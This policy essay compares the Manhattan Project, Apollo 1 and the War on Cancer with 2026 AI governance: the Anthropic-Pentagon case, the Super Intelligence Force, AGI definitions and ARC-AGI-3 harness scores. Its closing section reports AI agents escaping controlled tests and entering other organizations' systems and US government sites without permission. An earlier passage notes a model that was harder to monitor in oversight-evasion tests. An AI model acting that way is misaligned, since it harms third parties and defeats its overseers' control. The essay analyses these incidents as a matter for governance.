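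The two courts worried partly about different moments. Lin's finding that Anthropic has no remote control over an installed model addresses the fear of sabotage during an operation. It does less to address Katsas's concern, because the company trains each new version and decides what it should refuse. The department can test a model before using it, but no test covers every order a soldier might give. However, any developer could train a model to refuse orders. If that possibility is enough to justify action, the government could use the law against many suppliers. Anthropic had at least announced its limits in advance.

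In its October 13 request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every contractor. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On November 18, the administration asked the full court to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, while the rest of the government may use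 it.

Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's technology anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. One part of the government wanted the model for defense against hackers while another was telling contractors that Anthropic was a danger. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission would have had to settle such a disagreement, because it owned everything involved.

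### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force is so far the nearest thing to a single federal authority over AI. The name is misleading, since the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes Clayton, the force's head, as a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and became director of national intelligence in August 2026. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* shows that Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, is also a member. The force is supposed to deal with all the AI companies, but Michael is one of the main parties to the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

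A commentary in Il Giornale compares Clayton's appointment to Roosevelt's decision in 1942 to give the bomb to the Army. It argues that Trump has moved a decisive technology into the national security apparatus and, for now, shut Congress out. The point about Congress is fair, because it did not vote to create the Force, but the comparison with 1942 goes too far. Groves had factories, a huge budget and first claim on scarce materials. The Force only coordinates other agencies, and its report is due around February 1, 2027. Its published duties do not give it the power to license a model, stop a training run or take over a data center. Clayton is also a civilian, although much of the intelligence community he oversees belongs to the Defense Department.

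Other agencies have begun to organize around it. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton against foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from a small newsletter called The White Rabbit Report, describes an internal memorandum under which that task force also absorbs a unit set up to challenge state AI laws. If that is accurate, the arrangement could weaken the disclosure rules in California and New York without a federal law to replace them.

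The armed forces have a separate body with a firmer legal basis. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* created a Pentagon committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to prepare policy on evaluating and adopting AI. The committee somewhat resembles the Military Liaison Committee of 1946, but it has no civilian commission as its counterpart.

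The Force also has the double task that caused trouble for the Atomic Energy Commission. Trump asked it to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," which suggests he would put staying ahead first if the two conflicted.

### Who should decide

The case for military control is mainly about democracy and reliability. The president commands the armed forces and, unlike Amodei, is elected by voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but should not supply a vital system and keep control over its lawful uses. This argument is persuasive for operations already under way, but less so for surveillance, where the government would be relying on its own reading of laws that Congress wrote before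 these systems existed.

Companies know their models' weaknesses better than their customers do, and a firm that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason to say so. DuPont chose to leave the atomic weapons business, and Amodei likewise offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But one company's refusal does not protect the public for long if its rivals will do the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A joint refusal by all the leading firms would be more effective, but it could bring an antitrust case and would give a few executives a great deal of power over national defense.

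Gibbons worries about that kind of power when she compares the heads of AI companies with a president who can order a nuclear launch alone. She notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority, that polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Unlike a launched missile, a released model can be withdrawn if the company keeps it on its own servers.

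Her comparison also counts against simply transferring power from companies to the White House. Presidential control of the bomb grew out of the campaign for civilian control, because Truman kept the decision for himself to keep it from the generals. A president who took over the right to release AI models would also be deciding alone. Requiring a second approval, for example from an independent regulator, would address her worry more directly, whether a president or a chief executive made the first decision.

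The licensing system of 1954 is a better model for such a regulator than the monopoly of 1946, because it left the reactors in private hands. The regulator would need to be separate from any agency that promotes AI, and it would need a definition of what requires a license. A threshold for the computing used in training would be easy to write into law, but it would not distinguish a model sold to a hospital from one sold to an army. Rules on particular uses, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would have to apply to the government itself, and only Congress can impose those on an unwilling president. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, so the next Congress may be more interested in passing such rules, but Trump could veto them.

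## Goals that can and cannot be tested: the Moon landing and the War on Cancer

A government that licenses AGI, or pays someone to build it, needs a way to tell when AGI exists. The Manhattan Project and Apollo hardly had this problem, because anyone could see whether they had succeeded. President Nixon modeled the War on Cancer on both, but no single event would have shown everyone that it had succeeded.

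### Trinity and Kennedy's deadline

Before the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, the physicists did not know how well the plutonium bomb would work. Their bets on its force ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and Oppenheimer chose 300. Fermi, watching from about ten miles away, dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed. They landed about two and a half meters away, and from this he calculated a force of 10,000 tons. That was half the official figure, but no one needed an accurate measurement to know that the bomb had worked. People saw the flash more than 150 miles away.

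Kennedy's goal was just as easy to check, because anyone could see whether NASA had brought an astronaut back from the Moon by the end of 1969. Kennedy did not ask for scientific discoveries, a useful product or a permanent base. In *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*, the historian Haigh (2019) describes the aim as doing something absurdly expensive and difficult once, then repeating it a few times.

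A fixed goal and date let NASA plan backward. According to Haigh, managers started from the launch and worked out when each of thousands of subsystems had to be designed, ordered and ready for testing. This works only if nothing in the plan depends on a scientific breakthrough, since nobody can schedule one. NASA spent most of its money making existing technology more powerful, smaller or more reliable. The deadline also compromised safety, which became clear when three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967.

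### Choosing a route to the Moon

When Kennedy set the goal, NASA had 15 minutes of human spaceflight behind it and had not decided how to reach the Moon. It considered three main plans:

- Direct ascent needed an enormous new rocket, called Nova. The whole spacecraft would land on the Moon and fly home.
- Earth orbit rendezvous needed two launches of the smaller Saturn V. The crew would assemble or refuel the spacecraft near Earth, then land all of it on the Moon.
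- Lunar orbit rendezvous needed one Saturn V. The main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back to it.

John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, campaigned for lunar orbit rendezvous. Many of his colleagues thought it reckless, because nobody had yet brought two spacecraft together even near Earth, and a failure at the Moon would leave the astronauts beyond rescue. In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his superiors and wrote to Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator.

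His best argument was weight, which engineers could calculate from the rocket equation:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

m₀ is the mass before the engine fires, m₁ the mass afterward, Δv the change in speed and vₑ the exhaust speed. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a total Δv of about 4 kilometers per second, and the lander's exhaust speed was about 3.05 kilometers per second. The ratio m₀/m₁ is therefore about 3.7, so every ton that makes the round trip needs 2.7 tons of propellant. The command module, with the heat shield that the crew needed only for returning to Earth, weighed about 5.6 metric tons. Leaving it in orbit saved about 15 tons of propellant, roughly a third of the mass a Saturn V could send to the Moon.

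In mid-1962 NASA compared the plans on weight, cost, schedule and risk. It estimated that lunar orbit rendezvous would cost 10 to 15 percent less than the others and allow a landing six to eight months sooner. In June Wernher von Braun, who ran the center that built the rockets, surprised his staff by supporting it, although the Earth orbit plan would have given them more work. NASA announced its choice in July. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still disagreed and argued about it in front of the president in September, but NASA confirmed the decision in November.

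The dispute lasted more than a year and was often bitter, but everyone involved agreed on what would make a plan better, and they all calculated the same propellant figures from Newton's laws. NASA chose the cheaper method, which nobody had tried. This does not quite fit Haigh's view that NASA, given two workable methods, would take the better-proven and more expensive one.

### The campaign against cancer

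The philanthropist Mary Lasker had lobbied for medical research for decades, and the Moon landing gave her a new argument. In December 1969 her allies paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." It quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor who had pioneered drug treatment for childhood leukemia. Farber thought that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the Moon.

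In 1970 a Senate panel that included several of Lasker's friends recommended a separate cancer agency modeled on NASA. Congress also passed a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In his State of the Union address on January 22, 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and said it was time to turn the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" against cancer.

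Many scientists objected that nobody knew what turned a healthy cell into a cancerous one. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared a crash program to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Researchers did not isolate a human gene that causes cancer until about ten years later. Cancer is also a family of more than a hundred diseases, so a single cure was unlikely. Useful discoveries might come from any branch of biology, which was a good reason to keep cancer research in the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical science.

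The Senate voted 79 to 1 for a separate agency, but the House resisted. The compromise left the National Cancer Institute in place but made its director a presidential appointee who could send a budget request directly to the White House. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on December 23, 1971. It authorized $1.59 billion over three years for a "national effort against cancer," without defining success or setting a date for it.

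The institute's budget rose from $233 million in fiscal 1971 to about $760 million in 1976. The 1976 budget was large for medical research but only about 0.2 percent of federal spending, less than a tenth of Apollo's peak share. The fiscal 2025 budget was about $7.2 billion, roughly four times the 1971 figure after inflation.

### What happened to the death rate

Age-adjusted mortality is the fairest measure of the results because it removes the effect of an aging population. In federal records, the rate rose from about 199 cancer deaths per 100,000 people in 1971 to a peak of 215 in 1991. By 2023 it had fallen to 142, 34 percent below the peak and 29 percent below the 1971 rate. The annual number of deaths still rose, from about 335,000 in 1971 to about 613,000 in 2023, because the population grew and aged.

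Better treatment accounted for less than half of the improvement. Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and her colleagues estimated in 2024 how many deaths from five cancers Americans avoided between 1975 and 2020.

| Cancer | Deaths avoided | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking 98%, treatment 2% |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment 75%, screening 25% |
| Colorectal | 0.94 million | Screening 79%, treatment 21% |
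| Prostate | 0.36 million | Screening 56%, treatment 44% |
| Cervical | 0.16 million | Screening 100% |
| **Total** | **5.94 million** | **Prevention and screening 80%, treatment 20%** |

These are estimates from models, and the benefit of prostate screening is especially uncertain. The list also leaves out leukemia and other cancers where drugs accounted for most of the improvement. About nine in ten American children with the most common leukemia now survive for at least five years, compared with about one in ten in the 1960s. Still, the decline in smoking very likely mattered most. In April 1970 Nixon had signed a ban on cigarette advertising on radio and television, which took effect in the same month as his cancer speech and may have saved more lives than anything the speech led to.

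Critics called the war a failure before the death rate began to fall. In 1986 the statistician John Bailar and his colleague Elaine Smith pointed out that mortality was still rising after 15 years of heavy spending. They wanted money moved from treatment to prevention, and later figures support their view. The program plainly failed to deliver the cure Farber had promised.

Wellerstein thinks that verdict may be unjustified, given how many cancers doctors can now treat and how much biologists learned. One of the institute's largest early programs spent hundreds of millions of dollars looking for viruses that cause human cancer, and found few. But the search supported research on how viruses alter genes. Scientists used that research to find cancer genes in healthy cells, and later to identify HIV. Imatinib, a pill available by 2001, blocks the abnormal protein that causes one form of leukemia.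 Scientists at the institute also did much of the early work on the vaccine that prevents most cervical cancer.

The second reading is more convincing as a judgment of the research, although nobody can know what biologists would have found with ordinary budgets. But it doesn't support the idea of a crash program, because the benefits took decades and many came from work whose use nobody could have predicted in 1971.

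Officials later set cancer goals that anyone could check. In the 1980s the National Cancer Institute aimed to halve the death rate by 2000, but the rate fell by less than a tenth. In 2022 President Biden set a target of halving it within 25 years. Even with an easily measured target, it is hard to plan backward as NASA did, because no one knows which discoveries will be needed.

In a November 2026 opinion piece for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute urges Trump to direct the Genesis Mission, the government's AI program, to cure cancer before his term ends. Thayer admits that Nixon and Biden did not deliver on similar promises, but argues that medicine may now be short of computing power rather than ideas. Farber made a similar argument about money. Even if AI designed an excellent drug tomorrow, doctors would have to follow patients for years to learn whether it cured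 them, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Rival definitions of AGI

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. "Welcome to the AGI era," he told reporters (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

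More exact definitions exist, but they differ. OpenAI published one in its 2018 Charter. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter one for its surveys. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests psychologists use on people. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which builds puzzle tests for AI, gives its own definition in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Ethan Mollick proposed another in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of an Anthropic model released in November 2026.

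| Source | What counts as AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Brockman says yes for Astra, but the company has made no formal claim |
| Forecasting Research | A system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, for at most five times the cost | No; the median expert expects it in 2050 if it comes before 2100 |
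| *A Definition of AGI* | The range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities | 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 |
| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Not established for Astra |
| One Useful Thing | An AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | "Almost" for Claude Fable 5.2 |

Small differences in how AGI is defined can change whether a model qualifies. A model that beat the best professionals in 97 out of 100 office occupations would do "most" of that work, as the Charter requires, but would fail the forecasters' test because of the other three. The Charter also does not specify whether work includes physical labor. If physical labor counts, AI has much further to go. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that when Musk claimed in November that superintelligence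 had arrived, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there were still no fully self-driving cars or robots to match an eight-year-old. His objection does not apply to a definition limited to work on a computer.

The Charter requires autonomy, and Astra's record on it is mixed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating workflows with many steps. These scores do not show that Astra outperforms people at most work, but they do not rule it out, since people would not score 100 percent on all of these tests.

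The psychologists' definition does not require autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates different kinds of AGI definition, credits it with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so a developer cannot pass by choosing favorable subjects, but finds it unclear on whether a system may wait for a person's instructions. The total score can also hide a serious gap. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a model could still reach 90 percent with that zero.

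The forecasters' date of 2050 reflects their demanding definition as much as the speed of AI. They also answered in April and May 2026, before Astra, and may have been too cautious. The median expert in the survey predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model.

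### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with terms that depended on the arrival of AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Their 2019 deal let Microsoft sell only "pre-AGI" technology, so a declaration of AGI would have ended its rights to whatever OpenAI made next. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to settle a dispute with so much money at stake.

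According to documents reported by The Information, the companies later agreed, in 2023, that AGI would be achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check this threshold, but it had little to do with general intelligence. OpenAI might meet it with a very good advertising system, or fail to meet it after building a brilliant model if it gave the model away.

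In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. The panel never had to decide. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," and Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the new principles OpenAI published that month put less emphasis on AGI than its Charter does.

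Two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake could not find a definition of AGI they wanted to keep. A government that signed a contract for AGI would face the same difficulty, and the contractor might also lobby for an easier test. NASA did not have this problem with Apollo because it could confirm that Armstrong had landed on the Moon without asking a panel to decide.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

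The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into a simple game it has never seen, without instructions. The system has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. People can solve all the games. On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published two results for it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long histories. ARC Prize also tested Astra at several reasoning-effort settings.

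| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 measures a model and its software together. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's reasoning effort made almost no difference, and even with no extra reasoning it scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2 percent to completing every level.

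In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the Standard harness understated what an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do. This complaint is reasonable if the comparison is with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize also believes that a real AGI should be able to pass with it. But it is not reasonable to compare scores from different harnesses, as many news reports did when they set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7 percent, which is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

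Astra's efficiency relative to humans also depends on the measure. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark." But the 99.9 percent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same sum would pay for about 1,470 human attempts, many times the number of games in the test.

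ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The reason was the limits of the test, not the gap between the two scores. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It designs each test around things that people can do and current AI cannot, so a low score is good evidence that a system falls short of AGI, but a system that scores high may still have weaknesses the test doesn't cover.

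Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 show 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI's ability to improve itself. A government that had promised to reach AGI by passing ARC-AGI-3 would have met its goal within months without settling whether it had AGI.

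### Progress without a theory

Martin and Halina argued in 2019 that a crash program for AI would be a risky investment because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Spiegelman had made the same objection to the War on Cancer. But AI has improved enormously since 2019 without that understanding. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of the company's model Claude. Even if other mathematicians find a fault in the proof, few people in 2019 would have expected an AI system to get that far.

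Developers can use rules of thumb to predict fairly well how much better a larger model will get at guessing the next word of a text, but not which new abilities will follow. Houbolt could calculate the weight of a lunar lander before anyone built one, but nobody can calculate how much computing AGI requires, or be sure that computing is what current systems lack. Martin and Halina were too pessimistic about what money could achieve, but their point still counts against promising AGI by a certain date. Poor understanding is also a safety problem. Fried reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI called the decline serious.

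Governments have paid for broad AI programs before. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and cost roughly $400 million over ten years, aimed to build computers that could reason and converse. It produced working machines that hardly anyone bought. The American defense research agency DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade in pursuit of machine intelligence. Its three chosen demonstrations were a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The research was useful to later work on robots and military planning, but neither program came near its main goal. Although both had plenty to demonstrate, neither had an agreed result that would have marked its completion.

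### Narrower targets

One reply is to aim for a testable goal instead of AGI. Martin and Halina accepted that narrow goals, such as beating the best human at a particular task, usually have clear criteria. But they thought pursuing such goals would mean many separate projects, none resembling the Manhattan Project. Some narrow goals, though, could matter almost as much as AGI. AI that could do AI research might speed up everything else, and OpenAI has said it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

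Even this target needs careful wording. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI to write code. The definition is easy to understand, but no company will run the experiment, so deciding whether an AI meets it would depend on what the company's executives said they would do.

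A fair test of an automated researcher is possible. An outside body could give the AI system and several teams of experienced researchers the same unpublished problems, computing power and deadline. Judges could then assess the results without knowing who produced them, and other laboratories could try to replicate them. The organizers would have to set the passing mark and the harness beforehand, and use new problems each time so that developers could not train for them.

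Such a test would give a state program a target similar to Kennedy's, with a result that outsiders could check. It would not show how to reach the target, because nobody can work backward from an automated researcher to a list of parts. It would also reward reaching the ability that many people worried about the speed of AI would most like to delay. For them, the test would be more useful as a warning. If a company's system came close to passing, the company could have to stop and show regulators that the system was safe.

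## The Apollo 1 fire and safety under a deadline

NASA paused crewed Apollo flights in January 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad, and still reached the Moon before Kennedy's deadline. This looks like good evidence that a program can be fast and safe. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work after their AI agents entered other organizations' computers without permission, but these pauses were much shorter, and nobody outside the companies ordered them.

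### Pressure before the fire

Kennedy's deadline left little time for cautious testing. Wernher von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy upper stages, then add working ones on later flights. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, replaced this plan with "all-up" testing, in which every stage would be live on the first flight. A first-stage failure would destroy the upper stages and teach engineers little about them. But testing one stage at a time would use up several rockets before anyone had tried the complete vehicle, and von Braun later accepted that NASA could not have landed on the Moon by 1969 that way.

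According to *Searching for Order*, part of a NASA history, Mueller also argued to Congress and the budget office that going slower would cost more, because NASA would have to pay the same workforce for longer. The spacecraft alone was costing about $1 billion a year.

The main contractor for the spacecraft, North American Aviation, was struggling. Time reported in 1967 that the company had once run $250 million over its budget in a year, until NASA made it cut 3,000 employees. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo program, led a review of the company's management because of its "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo needed, according to NASA's text of the review. Phillips sent his findings to North American's president on December 19. James Webb, who ran NASA, apparently didn't know the report existed, and nobody told Congress about it.

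NASA later testified that North American had responded well and that the failings Phillips found had not led to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure. In their additional views to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), they pointed out that the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during Phillips's review, and that some of his conclusions resembled those of the accident investigators. They did not claim that the failings he found had caused the fire. But NASA had good reason, more than a year before the fire, to check North American's work closely.

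### How the fire started and spread

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside their command module, on top of an unfueled rocket. Their flight, now known as Apollo 1, was due to launch in February.

The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure of 14.7. Ordinary air is only about 21 percent oxygen, which contributes about 3.1 pounds of that pressure. The cabin therefore held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of outside air (16.7 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 5.4), and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. NASA planned to use pure oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch in space, so the risk of fire was greater in the rehearsal than it would have been in flight.

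The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* names an electrical arc near the floor on the left side of the cabin as the most likely cause of the fire. The wiring there was poorly protected and close to plenty of flammable material. The investigators never proved where the spark came from.

The astronauts could not get out because the inner hatch opened inward. Before the fire, the cabin's pressure was about 2 pounds per square inch higher than the pressure outside, which held the roughly 1,000-square-inch hatch shut with about 2,000 pounds of force. The fire quickly increased that force. Even in good conditions, opening the hatch took at least 90 seconds. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and the men soon lost consciousness from the toxic gases. Workers needed almost five minutes to remove the hatches, and the first firefighters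 arrived after nearly nine minutes.

No firefighters were standing by because NASA and North American had not classed the test as hazardous. They usually thought of hazardous tests as those with fuel or explosives, and the rocket's tanks were empty. Astronauts had also used pure oxygen safely throughout the Mercury and Gemini programs, and the Senate committee thought this had made people complacent. NASA had published research in 1964 on fires in such atmospheres.

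NASA had an argument that the test was safe. A fire needs oxygen, fuel and an ignition source, and officials believed they had eliminated every ignition source. That belief influenced their decisions to leave out a fire extinguisher and accept a slow hatch, though they also chose the hatch because a quick-opening one might open by accident in space. If they were wrong about ignition, the crew had almost no other protection.

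The deadline's contribution is harder to judge. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test instructions the evening before the rehearsal and four more that morning, which suggests haste, but the review board concluded that these changes did not cause the accident. Webb's testimony to the Senate committee that November is better evidence. He said the redesigned spacecraft used some knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but could not have applied "without major change in the whole schedule."

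### Twenty-one months without a crew

Webb set up the review board on the day of the fire. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and *Chariots for Apollo* lists the astronaut Frank Borman among them. The other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. The board took the burned cabin apart and set fire to a full-scale copy. The test fire matched the real one almost to the second, according to a magazine account quoted in *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. The board finished its report on April 5.

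NASA was largely investigating itself. Webb argued that outsiders would not understand such a complicated system well enough, and the Senate committee judged the board objective because it criticized NASA so severely. But the Phillips review became public during the congressional hearings. Congress was better placed than the board to ask what NASA's managers had known and whom they had told, although the board was good at finding out what had burned.

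NASA removed most of the flammable material from the cabin, ordered a hatch that opened outward in seconds, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. It also created a flight safety office separate from the managers responsible for the schedule. George Low took over NASA's spacecraft office, and North American replaced the head of its space division. NASA promised that no crew would fly until the astronauts were satisfied with the spacecraft.

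Apollo 7 carried the next crew in October 1968, nearly 21 months after the fire. In the meantime, NASA continued testing without crews, flying the complete Saturn V in November 1967 and again in April 1968. By May 1967, it had raised its estimate of Apollo's total cost by $472 million, or about 2 percent, mostly because the launches would now take longer.

The Senate committee wanted NASA to keep the 1969 date because a schedule helped managers control the program, but it also wanted NASA to put safety first, "even at the expense of target dates." Brooke and Percy added that landing in the 1970s would not be a disaster. NASA never needed this permission to miss the date, because Apollo 11 landed more than five months before the deadline.

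### How much of the success was luck

NASA met its deadline despite the 21-month stop partly because other hardware was late too. The lunar module did not carry a crew until March 1969, so NASA would have spent some of those months waiting for it anyway.

NASA also recovered time by taking a large risk. On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. In August, Low proposed sending Apollo 8 around the Moon on the next Saturn V. The lunar module was not ready, and American intelligence suggested that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon. Engineers found the causes of the April failures and tested their repairs on the ground, but not on another uncrewed flight. Borman, Jim Lovell and Bill Anders reached lunar orbit on December 24, 1968.

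In April 1970 an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon, and the main spacecraft lost most of its power and oxygen. The crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had carried no lunar module, so the same failure would almost certainly have killed its crew. The tank burst because, as on Apollo 1, a fire started in oxygen. Switches inside the tank could handle 28 volts, but NASA had started using 65 volts on the ground, and nobody had replaced them. The switches failed before launch, which let a heater damage the wiring, and a spark later started the fire.

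Eleven Apollo crews flew and all of them came home, but eleven flights are too few to show that the program was safe at that pace. If each flight had a 10 percent chance of killing its crew, the chance of eleven safe returns would still be 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent. Apollo 13 suggests the crews were partly lucky. The record does support the narrower claim that NASA could stop for a serious fault, correct it and still meet its deadline.

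### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned runs stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

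Anthropic then found that Claude had entered three organizations' systems during tests, and paused some of its own reinforcement learning. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two pauses. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safeguards.

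In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It was the company's second halt in three months, and OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). A few days later OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions.

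OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after tightening its security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced another delay, this time to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

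| Stop | Who ordered it | What stopped, and for how long | Whether rivals stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1, 1967 | NASA, for every contractor | Crewed flights, nearly 21 months | Soviet crewed flights stopped for 18 months after a separate fatal accident |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | Some training, two weeks; the largest runs, longer | Anthropic paused some training separately |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning, several weeks | OpenAI paused some training separately |
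| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, 11 days | No matching pause announced |
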